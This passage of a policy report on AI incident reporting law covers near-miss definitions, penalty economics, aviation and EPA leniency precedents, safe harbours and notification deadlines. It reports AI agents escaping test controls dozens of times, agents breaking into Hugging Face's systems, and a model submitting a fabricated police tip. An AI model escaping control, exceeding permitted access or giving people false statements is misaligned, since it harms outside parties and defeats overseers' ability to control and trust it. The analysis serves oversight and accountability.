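| EU AI Act | Yes, and mostly serious | Arguable; OpenAI notified the authorities | Not covered |
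| OECD | Yes, but often with no minimum severity | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| OpenAI's proposal | No | Covered | Perhaps covered |
| Federal guidance | No | Covered as a control incident | Covered as control incidents or near misses |

Only the federal definitions clearly cover the warning signs. But they come from voluntary guidance that was not drafted as a statute. A company could disagree with a regulator over which actions are "significant" or what an "implicit" policy forbids. The agencies tell companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. If a legislature made these words mandatory without more detail, each company would probably apply a different threshold.

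### The case for reporting near misses

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. One argument for this is that such events come before harm. OpenAI had a month or more of warning before the attack, and it has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If OpenAI had been required to report those signals, an outside official might have asked why the tests were continuing, and its staff would at least have had to write down a reason.

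Near misses and contained incidents are also more common than disasters, so they give analysts more data. The attorney general alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The allegations are not yet proved, and the state and the company may count incidents differently. Still, one developer's tests seem to have produced dozens of events that could inform policy, at a time when the July breaches triggered no reporting duty in California.

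A developer can also learn the most from failures during testing, because it controls the environment and can log everything the agents do, whereas customers' systems may keep poor records. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries systematically monitor near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is the volume of reports. Automated monitors can generate large numbers of alerts that humans have to sort through, and Sidhu and colleagues expect it to become harder to balance sensitivity against this burden as systems grow. A regulator's workload depends heavily on which events the law covers. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, the regulator would receive 400 reports, about eight a week, and a few analysts could read them all. If the same companies together ran ten million agent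 sessions a day and their monitors flagged one in 100,000, the regulator would receive 36,500 alerts a year, many of them false alarms. A near-miss trigger should therefore apply only to events that a person or a reliable test has confirmed.

Vague wording is a more serious problem. Almost any mistake by a capable agent could foreseeably lead to something worse, so a cautious company might report thousands of near misses while a less cautious one reported none. Whether a company reports an event can depend on a single judgement. OpenAI's staff looked at the evidence after the June alert and thought the test could go on, so they might also have decided that the event was not a near miss.

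Drafters can reduce this problem by defining near misses with a list of facts. "An agent tried to connect to a network that its operator had blocked" is easier to apply consistently than "an event that presented a foreseeable risk". The list would need regular revision, since agents will fail in ways nobody has listed, and a general clause could cover new cases in the meantime.

Differences in monitoring also distort counts of near misses more than counts of disasters. A disaster usually has a victim who notices it, as Hugging Face did, but nobody outside the company sees an agent fail to escape from a test. A developer could halve its near-miss count by switching off half its monitors, so the law should require developers to report changes in monitoring alongside the count.

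These objections are stronger against a duty to report a broad range of events in the same detail than against any collection of near misses. A law can require companies to report every grave event in detail without requiring the same detail about thousands of minor ones.

### Different reports for different events

European law already grades its deadlines by the type of harm. The same idea can determine how much a company must say about an event. One possible division for AI agents is:

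| Event | Example | What the company sends |
|---|---|---|
| Grave incident | A death or serious injury; theft of a frontier model's weights; an agent inside an outsider's systems or in control of the developer's own critical systems | An individual report at once |
| Contained control incident | An agent reaches the internet without permission but does no known damage | A short record of each event, in a regular batch |
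| Near miss | An agent tries to reach a blocked network and fails | A count by category, with the amount of use in the same period |

The first row makes weight theft reportable again, without the injury requirement, and would cover the attack on Hugging Face and the later break-in at OpenAI. The second and third rows supply the larger number of events needed to measure trends, but they would not work well as an early warning. A quarterly batch covering April to June would probably have reached the office too late to prevent the July attack, so a law also needs a rule for moving an event up a row. For example, several contained incidents with the same cause within a month could together require an immediate report.

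California's legislature could require large developers to add a table of near-miss counts to the summaries of internal-use risk they already send the state. At present, the summaries must cover only the company's assessments of risk, so a company can comply without listing any events.

The reporting trigger will need revision as AI agents change, but SB 53 does not assign that task to anyone. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but not "critical safety incident." Adding that term to the list would be a small amendment and would give the legislature a regular occasion to use the reports.

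### One incident or thousands

Even a precise legal definition of an incident can leave the count uncertain. The July events could count as one incident, four (one for each organisation known to be affected) or about 700 (one for each agent that attacked Hugging Face). The OECD definition allows a "series of events" to count as a single incident but does not specify where a series ends.

The definition of a single incident can change the apparent trend. Suppose a flaw causes an AI agent to delete users' files in 3,000 of 10 million sessions in one quarter. The developer improves the agent, and in the next quarter the flaw appears in 600 of 12 million sessions. An office that counts each flaw as one incident would see no change, even though the rate fell from 300 to 50 per million sessions. Counting each affected session as an incident would show the improvement, but the many incidents from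 this one flaw could then make it hard to notice twenty rarer and more dangerous flaws in the annual total.

The law can require companies to count both distinct failures and occurrences. A company would file one incident record for each underlying failure and state how many times it occurred, how many sessions or agents it involved, and how many outside parties it affected. Analysts could then count distinct failures to see whether new kinds were appearing, and use the occurrence counts to measure how common each one was.

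This approach needs a rule for grouping occurrences, because a company may prefer to add an embarrassing event to an old record. Occurrences could share a record if they have the same cause in the same version of a system. A failure that returns after the company has declared it fixed would need a new record, as would any grave incident that harms a new outside party. The cause will often be unknown at first, so the office must be able to merge or split records later. Under SB 53, a developer "may" file an amended report when it learns more, but does not have to. A drafter who wants accurate counts would have to require amended reports.

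The grouping rule also affects penalties. California's fines apply per violation, so if each of the 3,000 deletions were a separate reportable incident, a company that failed to disclose one flaw could in theory face 3,000 fines. A statute can prevent this by defining failure to file an incident record as a single violation, however many occurrences the record should have contained.

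## Setting penalties and protections so that firms report

A company that knows an event is reportable still has to decide whether to report it. If it cared only about its expected losses, it would report when

C < p × (F + H)

C is the cost of reporting, including staff time and any lawsuits or bad publicity that result. p is the chance that somebody exposes the incident if the company conceals it. F is the fine for failing to report, and H is the company's other losses from exposure, such as lost customers, lost contracts and damages.

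Suppose reporting would cost a company $5 million, the chance of exposure is 20%, and the fine (F) is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation. The company has a financial reason to report only if F and H total at least $25 million, so H must be at least $24 million. The fine adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of concealment.

The table starts from a company with less to lose, for which H is $10 million, and changes one quantity at a time.

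| Change | Expected cost of concealing | Cost of reporting | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 million | $5 million | No |
| Fine rises from $1 million to $3 million | $2.6 million | $5 million | No |
| Chance of exposure rises from 20% to 50% | $5.5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Other losses rise from $10 million to $30 million | $6.2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Cost of reporting falls to $2 million | $2.2 million | $2 million | Yes |

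A legislature that relied on the fine alone would have to set it above $15 million.

Raising H can backfire, because a report may cause some of the same losses as exposure. Suppose exposure would cost a company $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, and reporting would cost it 30% of that, or $15 million. Concealment has an expected cost of $10.2 million, so the company stays quiet. If public anger doubled the $50 million, reporting would cost $30 million and concealment $20.2 million, giving the company even more reason to stay quiet. Larger losses encourage reporting only when the share of them caused by a report is smaller than the chance of exposure. Confidential handling and legal protection reduce that share.

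The chance of exposure also varies between events. Hugging Face noticed the agents in its servers, but an outsider is unlikely to notice an agent that briefly escapes a developer's own test network. If p is 2%, F plus H must reach $250 million to justify a $5 million reporting cost. Penalties therefore give firms the least reason to report near misses and contained incidents, and analysts need many of those reports.

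Uncertainty about which events must be reported weakens the fine further, since a company may escape it by arguing that the law did not cover the event. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute suggests that uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. These cases are weak evidence about the effect of heavy fines, because the Commission could not fine providers like OpenAI until August 2026.

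Companies sometimes report even when the inequality gives them little reason to. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during a test. A reputation for candour can be worth money, and some managers think they ought to report. But if only such companies report, the data won't be representative of the industry.

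### What economic theory supports

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how lenient an authority should be to people who confess. In their model, the authority examines people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds has committed a harmful act. It then adds another option: anyone who confesses pays a smaller sanction, r, and avoids examination. Wrongdoers confess if

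r ≤ p × s

If the authority sets r equal to p × s, wrongdoers expect to pay the same amount whether or not they confess, so leniency does not weaken deterrence. The authority saves the cost of examining those who confess. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a larger one.

The discount for self-reporting has to be large. If the full sanction is $10 million and the chance of detection is 20%, a firm that stays silent can expect to pay $2 million on average, so the reduced sanction should be $2 million. A 25% discount would leave $7.5 million to pay, and firms would have little reason to report. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small to encourage reporting. They also noted that some people underestimate the risk of being caught or don't realise they have broken a rule.

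The result assumes that people know what they did and how likely the authority is to catch them, that examinations reveal the truth, and that processing a confession costs nothing. It still holds if examinations make some errors, but the cost of processing confessions can outweigh the saving. The basic model also assumes that the maximum sanction is at least as large as the harm. The AI laws are far from meeting that condition, since their fines are $1 million and their definition of catastrophe starts at $1 billion in property damage. A 20% chance of a $1 million fine would justify a reduced fine of $200,000 for a developer that reports, which might be less than its legal fees for preparing the report.

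A bigger difference between Kaplow and Shavell's model and the AI laws is that the model's authority controls both the penalty for the harmful act and the discount for confessing. SB 53 mainly fines companies for failing to disclose, so a company that reports an incident on time usually owes nothing under that law, unless the report reveals that it broke its own safety framework. Such a company fears courts and other agencies more, and a discount on SB 53's fines would barely reduce that fear.

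Two other implications of the model are easier to use. First, when an authority already knows about a harmful act and is looking for the culprit, the discount should be large if the authority has little evidence and small once it has a lot. A statute could apply this by giving the most protection to a company that reports before any outsider knows. Second, in a version of the model with several kinds of harmful act, the authority most often examines those who say they did nothing. An AI office with few auditors might therefore start with large developers that file no reports.

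### Aviation's protection for honest mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American aviation, offers people who file reports much more than a reduced penalty. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes flying into the corner of a controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction to "remain clear" and he thought he was "cleared". He reported the mistake to NASA, which protected his identity. Reporting promptly also gave him limited immunity from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) penalties. To qualify, a pilot must file within ten days, and the FAA excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents.

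Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. Its more than two million reports show that people will use such a channel, but not how much of that use is due to immunity or how much safer flying became as a result. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of the programme's overall effectiveness.

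The reports are also a biased sample. Pilots have the most reason to file after an error that the FAA might penalise, so mistakes that break no rule are probably underrepresented. Several people may also report the same event. The database can show how a misheard instruction leads to a violation, but a rise in such reports does not necessarily mean that pilots are mishearing more often.

A reader commenting on Accascina's article raised another problem with copying the system. Air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without a report, whereas the public learned of many AI incidents only because developers chose to disclose them. In terms of the inequality, a pilot has a high chance of exposure and little to lose by reporting. Immunity would give an AI developer less to lose by reporting, but the chance of exposure would stay low.

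The system mostly protects individuals, who fear losing their licences, while the AI laws require companies to report. Protecting individuals still matters inside a company, because an engineer who expects blame may never tell the managers who have to file the report. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 addresses this problem while keeping reporting mandatory. It requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and other aviation staff to report listed kinds of safety occurrence within 72 hours, and lets them report other occurrences voluntarily.

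In return, the regulation restricts punishment. Employers generally may not penalise staff for what they report. Outside criminal law, member states may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach they learned of only through a report. Wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk are not protected. A drafter can therefore combine a duty to report with leniency by punishing failures to report more reliably than honest mistakes. The AI laws impose the duty, but their incident-reporting provisions lack this kind of leniency.

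### The EPA's leniency for companies

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Audit Policy, in place since 1995, is a closer precedent for AI developers because it offers leniency to companies. To qualify, a company must find the violation through its own audits or compliance system and disclose it in writing within 21 days, before a regulator or anyone else would probably have revealed it. It must usually correct the violation within 60 days and take steps to prevent another. In return, the EPA reduces or waives penalties and gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution.

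EPA's self-disclosure policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003, and EPA (2020) still described it as a "robust program".

Many of the disclosures concerned minor matters. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy over two years with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but were caught breaking environmental law. Companies tended to use the policy to disclose failures to file required reports, and less often to disclose illegal emissions or permit breaches. Large companies were also more likely to use the policy. An AI office that offered similar terms might receive many admissions of late paperwork and few accounts of AI agents escaping their controls.

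Researchers disagree about whether enforcement makes companies more likely to disclose violations. Toffel and Short found that facilities were more likely to disclose after an inspection or prosecution, or when the EPA had singled them out for extra scrutiny. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. This difference may arise because it used companies that regulators had caught as its comparison group, and those companies had probably faced a good deal of enforcement themselves.

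Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed went on to improve their regulatory compliance and environmental performance. They give more detail in an earlier working paper. They matched facilities that had disclosed with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. The sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed.

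After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than expected from the comparison group. Releases fell by 23% at facilities with clean recent records, but by only 7% at those with recent violations, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Inspectors also visited disclosing facilities with clean records 23% less often, but did not measurably reduce visits to those with poor records.

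The study is careful but can't establish that leniency caused the improvement. A manager who had already decided to clean up a plant might also have decided to disclose, and matching plants on past records would not reveal the earlier decision. The facilities also reported their own data on accidental releases. The results give a drafter more reason to expect that developers with good internal monitoring will submit useful reports than that a safe harbour will reform careless developers.

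Even though the EPA had a written policy, companies could not be sure how it would react to a disclosure. One inspector told the researchers she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed a violation. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area probably makes them in others. An AI office could reduce this uncertainty by publishing rules on when a report will lead to an investigation.

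### Lawsuits and legal privilege

A good incident report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same details could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Developers now have reason to worry about this because California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach relies partly on OpenAI's alleged admissions about losing control of its agents.

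The state AI laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but the exemption alone does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. Companies may respond by having lawyers direct their investigations, because legal privilege can protect communications made to obtain legal advice, though not the underlying facts. The office may then receive a short factual report while the company keeps the detailed analysis of causes in its lawyers' files or, worse, its engineers avoid writing that analysis down.

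A legislature could create a privilege for incident reports. Companies wanted similar protection for their environmental audits, but the EPA refused. American aviation law has a narrower rule. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's final accident reports, which contain its conclusions about causes, as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. An AI law could similarly keep a developer's analysis of causes out of court while leaving logs and witnesses available. A victim would then be no worse off than if the company had never written the analysis.

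IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes broader safe harbours to protect developers from legal liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a bond before joining and recover it gradually by participating in good faith. Forfeiting the bond would work like a larger fine. If concealment had a 20% chance of being exposed, a $50 million bond would add $10 million to its expected cost, provided somebody had the authority to decide that the company had acted in bad faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot makes sense because nobody has yet measured how AI developers respond to such protection.

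### SAFE, an industry scheme without a safe harbour

In August 2026, an industry coalition called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a reporting scheme modelled on NASA's. Hugging Face, Nvidia and Cisco were among the members that helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish guidance such as tests and detection rules. Its drafters want independent governance so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings.

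The draft would apply to organisations that join. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system:

- gets into or exploits an outsider's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve the agents' prompts, actions, tool calls and permissions. They would have to report even if no harm was intended or the target was believed to be simulated. These rules would cover the attack on Hugging Face.

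Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Customers would receive notice within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The scheme copies NASA's confidentiality but not the FAA's immunity. Axios reports that it has no formal safe harbour. Under the draft quoted in TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so the detailed records that members preserve for SAFE could become evidence against them. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That is encouraging, but companies can support a draft without having an embarrassing incident to report.

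Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body that neither regulates the industry nor has a commercial interest in it. Under SAFE, governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". He wants SAFE to keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that others can review.

An industry scheme can't grant immunity from a state's laws, but a legislature can. The legislature could protect near-miss reports sent to SAFE or a similar body, provided the body is independent, publishes its findings and gives the state standardised data. Without the data requirement, the best evidence might end up in a private database that policymakers can't analyse.

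### Whether safe harbours excuse negligence

A company that can erase a penalty by reporting promptly has less reason to prevent the incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) favours liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor" as a backstop to other rules. Kaplow and Shavell's result gives this position some support, because it justifies a reduced sanction equal to what the wrongdoer would otherwise expect to pay, and complete immunity falls below that amount. Safe harbours may also keep information from the public. The Society of Environmental Journalists asked whether it was acceptable for the Audit Policy and similar state policies to shield information about potentially serious pollution.

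Supporters usually answer that the law can exclude the worst conduct. The EPA does this by excluding serious harm and repeated violations. Copying those exclusions would leave little for a Californian safe harbour to cover, because three of the state's four kinds of critical safety incident require injury or disaster. Safe harbours are better suited to near misses and contained incidents, where the law has less harm to excuse and the office is unlikely to learn of the event otherwise. For grave incidents, the law can protect the analysis of causes without excusing the conduct.

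Deadlines also address part of the objection. A company that waits until a journalist calls should not receive the same protection as one that reports within days. The law can also make protection conditional on fixing the failure. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures and then checking that they do. The EPA's 60-day limit may be too short if a repair requires retraining a model, but the office could require the company to restrict the model until the repair is done.

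These terms could apply to the three levels of event as follows.

| Event | Penalty for concealment | Protection for a prompt report |
|---|---|---|
| Grave incident | A fine that grows each day | Courts can't admit the analysis of causes; victims keep their claims, and other penalties still apply |
| Contained control incident | A fine for each missing record | The state waives penalties for any breach of the company's own framework that the report reveals, if the company fixes the cause on time |
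| Near miss | A fine for false or missing totals | The state can't use the totals to penalise the company for the events themselves |

A daily fine would strengthen the weakest part of the present laws. At $100,000 a day, a company that concealed a grave incident for a year would owe $36.5 million if exposed. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected fine is $7.3 million, which is more than a $5 million reporting cost even if the fine were the only consequence of exposure. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the full fine would still be less than 0.4% of that revenue.

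Fines that grow over time can discourage late reporting. A company that has stayed silent for six months would owe about $18 million on the day it came forward, so it might keep quiet. The statute could waive most of the accumulated fine if the company reports the incident before anyone else exposes it, and charge the full amount if someone else exposes it first.

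## Choosing deadlines and recipients: the record of breach notification

If a disclosure law's fine grows each day a report is late, the law has to state when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, and who receives the report. Lawmakers have been setting these terms for cyber breaches since 2002, when California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people if an intruder obtains their personal data.

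### Four kinds of breach notification

Most state breach laws require notice without unreasonable delay, and a growing number set a specific deadline. California's has been 30 days since January 2026. Many states also require a report to the state attorney general, and several attorneys general publish the reports they receive. Maine's list gives the date of each breach, the date the company discovered it and the number of people affected, so anyone can work out how long each company took to discover its breach.

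The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify a national authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authorities keep the individual reports and mostly publish totals, which are hard to compare. The law firm DLA Piper's annual survey counted 33,471 notifications in the Netherlands in the year to January 2025 and 27,829 in Germany. The Netherlands had more than five times as many per head, probably because of differences in reporting habits more than differences in security.

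Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Form 8-K has required American public companies to disclose, within four business days, cybersecurity incidents they judge material, meaning important to investors. Anyone can read the filings, but companies write them in free text, so an analyst has to extract the facts by hand.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but it still has no final rule. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that it was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure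 cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of CISA's parent department.

| Regime | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who can analyse the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breach laws | Usually on discovery | Varies; 30 days in California | Anyone, where the attorney general publishes them |
| GDPR | When the company becomes aware | 72 hours | National authorities; outsiders mostly see totals |
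| SEC Item 1.05 | When the company decides the incident is material | Four business days | Anyone |
| CIRCIA (pending) | When the company reasonably believes an incident occurred; for ransoms, on payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | CISA, which must publish anonymised findings |

### Whether breach laws reduced harm

States passed their breach disclosure laws in different years, which allowed Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) to estimate the laws' effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* They analysed consumer complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. To isolate the change that followed each law, they controlled for lasting differences between states and trends that all states shared. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. An earlier version, with data only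 up to 2006, had found no statistically significant effect.

The complaints are an imperfect measure. Many victims never complain or don't know how a thief got their details. A breach notice may also prompt people to check their accounts and report a theft they would otherwise have missed, and these extra reports would hide part of the laws' benefit.

The researchers measured harm with complaints from victims, which existed before most of the laws and did not depend on whether companies obeyed them. Breach notices alone could not have shown whether the laws reduced theft, because a new law produces more notices either way. The study of reports to attorneys general that Wei and Heim cite also relied on consumer complaints. AI policy has no comparable long-running record from victims, so a legislature that wants to know whether its reporting law reduces harm should start collecting one before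 the law takes effect.

Companies also seem to withhold the worst cases. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that American public companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld attack, against 0.7% for attacks that companies disclosed. The paper estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened.

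Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack, so the difference in share prices probably overstates the difference in severity. The study also can't include attacks that nobody discovered, and it predates the SEC's 2023 rule. But if its interpretation is right, missing reports not only lower the count but also make the average incident look milder than it is.

### Early reports are thin and sometimes wrong

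In February 2024, hackers attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, told investors within about a day that it suspected hackers associated with a nation state. About a week later it identified the attackers as a criminal ransomware group. In July the company gave the federal health department a placeholder figure of 500 people affected. It raised the figure to 100 million in October, 190 million the following January, and finally about 192.7 million.

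The first notice was still useful because hospitals and pharmacies needed to know that the system was down, whoever had attacked it. But an analyst who compiled statistics from first reports would have recorded the wrong kind of attacker and missed nearly all the people affected. The figure of 500 came five months after the attack, so a longer deadline alone would not have solved the problem.

Filings under Item 1.05 have a similar weakness. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed the rule's first year and found that fewer than one in ten disclosures described the incident's material impact, although the rule is mainly meant to inform investors of that impact. The SEC requires companies to amend their filings once they determine facts they did not have at first. The GDPR also lets companies provide information in phases.

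Staged reporting, with a short first notice and fuller reports later, lets officials raise an alarm from the first notice and analysts study causes and trends from the later reports. The law must make the later reports compulsory, because a company has little reason to volunteer bad news after public attention has moved on. The office should also keep every version so that it can learn how far off first estimates usually are.

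### When the clock starts

The SEC's deadline is less strict than it looks because the company itself decides when an incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay, a standard that leaves room for argument. Paul Hastings found that companies made 78% of disclosures within eight days of discovering the incident, so those that filed were mostly prompt. That figure doesn't show how many companies discovered an incident and never decided that it was material.

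Companies have also disagreed about which heading to use. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each filed under Item 1.05 while stating that they had not found a material effect. That May, the head of the SEC's company filings division asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary disclosures, and many then did. Anyone counting Item 1.05 filings could have mistaken this change for a fall in attacks.

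A law can start the reporting period earlier. Under CIRCIA, it will start when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, before it has finished investigating. American health privacy rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. This gives a company less reason to avoid looking for breaches, but a regulator has to judge how diligent the company was, which is difficult without access to its logs.

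Even the strictest of these deadlines can leave most of a delay uncovered. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data but did not rule out submitting forms.

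Anthropic told the police that it had discovered the incident on 28 September. It notified them on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also reported, and published an account two days later. The police had not known about the tip because their system had flagged it as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
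|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip (occurrence) | |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it (detection) | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police (notification) | 9 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 2 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Hoefer uses the case to separate detection time from reporting time, which such a complaint combines. Detection took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notification. A law that required notice within an hour of discovery would have saved nine days. Shortening the other 72 would have taken better monitoring, or regular reviews of what the model had done on live websites.

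A reporting form should therefore have separate fields for the dates of occurrence, detection and notification. The only date California's reporting channel must collect is "the date of the critical safety incident". The office will know when each report arrives, but it can't tell whether a company took two months to notice an incident or noticed it at once and waited two months to report it.

Missing event dates can also distort trends. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that databases usually record AI incidents by the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event. In its sample of 75 autonomous vehicle incidents, the delay averaged 170 days. If an office recorded only report dates, a company that searched its old logs and reported what it found in October would appear to have had a spike in incidents that month,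 even if they had occurred at a steady rate since spring.

The opposite error affects the most recent months, because some of their incidents haven't been reported yet. Public health agencies correct for this by "nowcasting", which uses past delays to estimate how many cases are still to come:

estimated incidents = reports so far ÷ share of incidents usually reported by this point

If the office normally receives 60% of reports within three months of the incident, 30 reports about incidents from three months ago imply that companies will eventually report about 50. This estimate leaves out incidents that companies never report, and it fails if companies start reporting faster or slower. To calculate it, the office needs the dates of both the incident and the report.

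### The deadlines in the AI laws

The AI laws differ more in their deadlines than in their definitions.

| Law | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York: RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI systems | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents |

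These European limits apply to systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical care. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. The code uses the same limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for similar harms and adds a limit of 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Companies that sign it also agree to update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to file a final report within 60 days after that.

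One possible reason for treating a power failure as more urgent than a death is that infrastructure disruptions can spread, so early notice can prevent further harm. It may also take longer to establish whether an AI system contributed to a death. A drafter could likewise give the shortest deadline to events that are continuing or likely to recur, whatever harm they have done so far.

The false tip was almost certainly not a critical safety incident, but it shows how the American deadlines would apply. Anthropic's nine days would meet California's limit and miss New York's by six days. California's deadline runs from discovery, so the 72 days before discovery would not count. New York's would run from an earlier date only if Anthropic had reason to believe before 28 September that something had gone wrong.

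California's 24-hour notice also need not go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has to compile the annual statistics. The developer must notify "an authority" appropriate to the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency, but has 15 days from discovery to report to the office. A local police force might receive an urgent warning about an AI agent two weeks before the only state office set up to understand it. The legislature could fix this by requiring the developer to send the office a copy of the 24-hour notice.

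The people at risk may need the warning most. State breach laws began with a duty to tell the people affected, but SB 53's reporting provisions don't require a developer to notify an organisation harmed by its model. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a report filed 72 hours after it began would have arrived too late to help stop it. For grave incidents, a statute could copy SAFE's draft rule on telling affected organisations as soon as possible and add a 24-hour limit.

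A 24-hour limit is realistic only if the first notice can be short and companies aren't penalized for mistakes in it. Engineers who are still trying to stop an agent shouldn't have to explain what caused the incident. A company should also be able to withdraw a false alarm without penalty if it explains why. Otherwise, it will delay reporting until it is certain. California's 15-day deadline could then apply to the first full report instead of the first notice.

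### One incident and many records

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security published *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*. The department counted 52 federal reporting requirements, in force or proposed, with differing definitions, deadlines and forms. It recommended a model definition, a model deadline and a common form, and asked agencies to study how they could share the reports they received.

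The problem has persisted since the report. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. New federal rules will also require contractors that handle sensitive information to report breaches within 72 hours, according to Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026). Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" went into fitting CIRCIA's final rule into existing requirements.

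Companies complain about the cost of filing several times, but duplicate reports also make incidents harder to count. From January 2027, California, New York and Illinois will each receive reports about largely the same incidents. Suppose they count 12, 10 and 9 incidents respectively in a year and publish only those totals. Readers could then tell only that the number of separate incidents was between 12, if California's list includes every incident on the other two, and 31, if no incident appears on more than one list.

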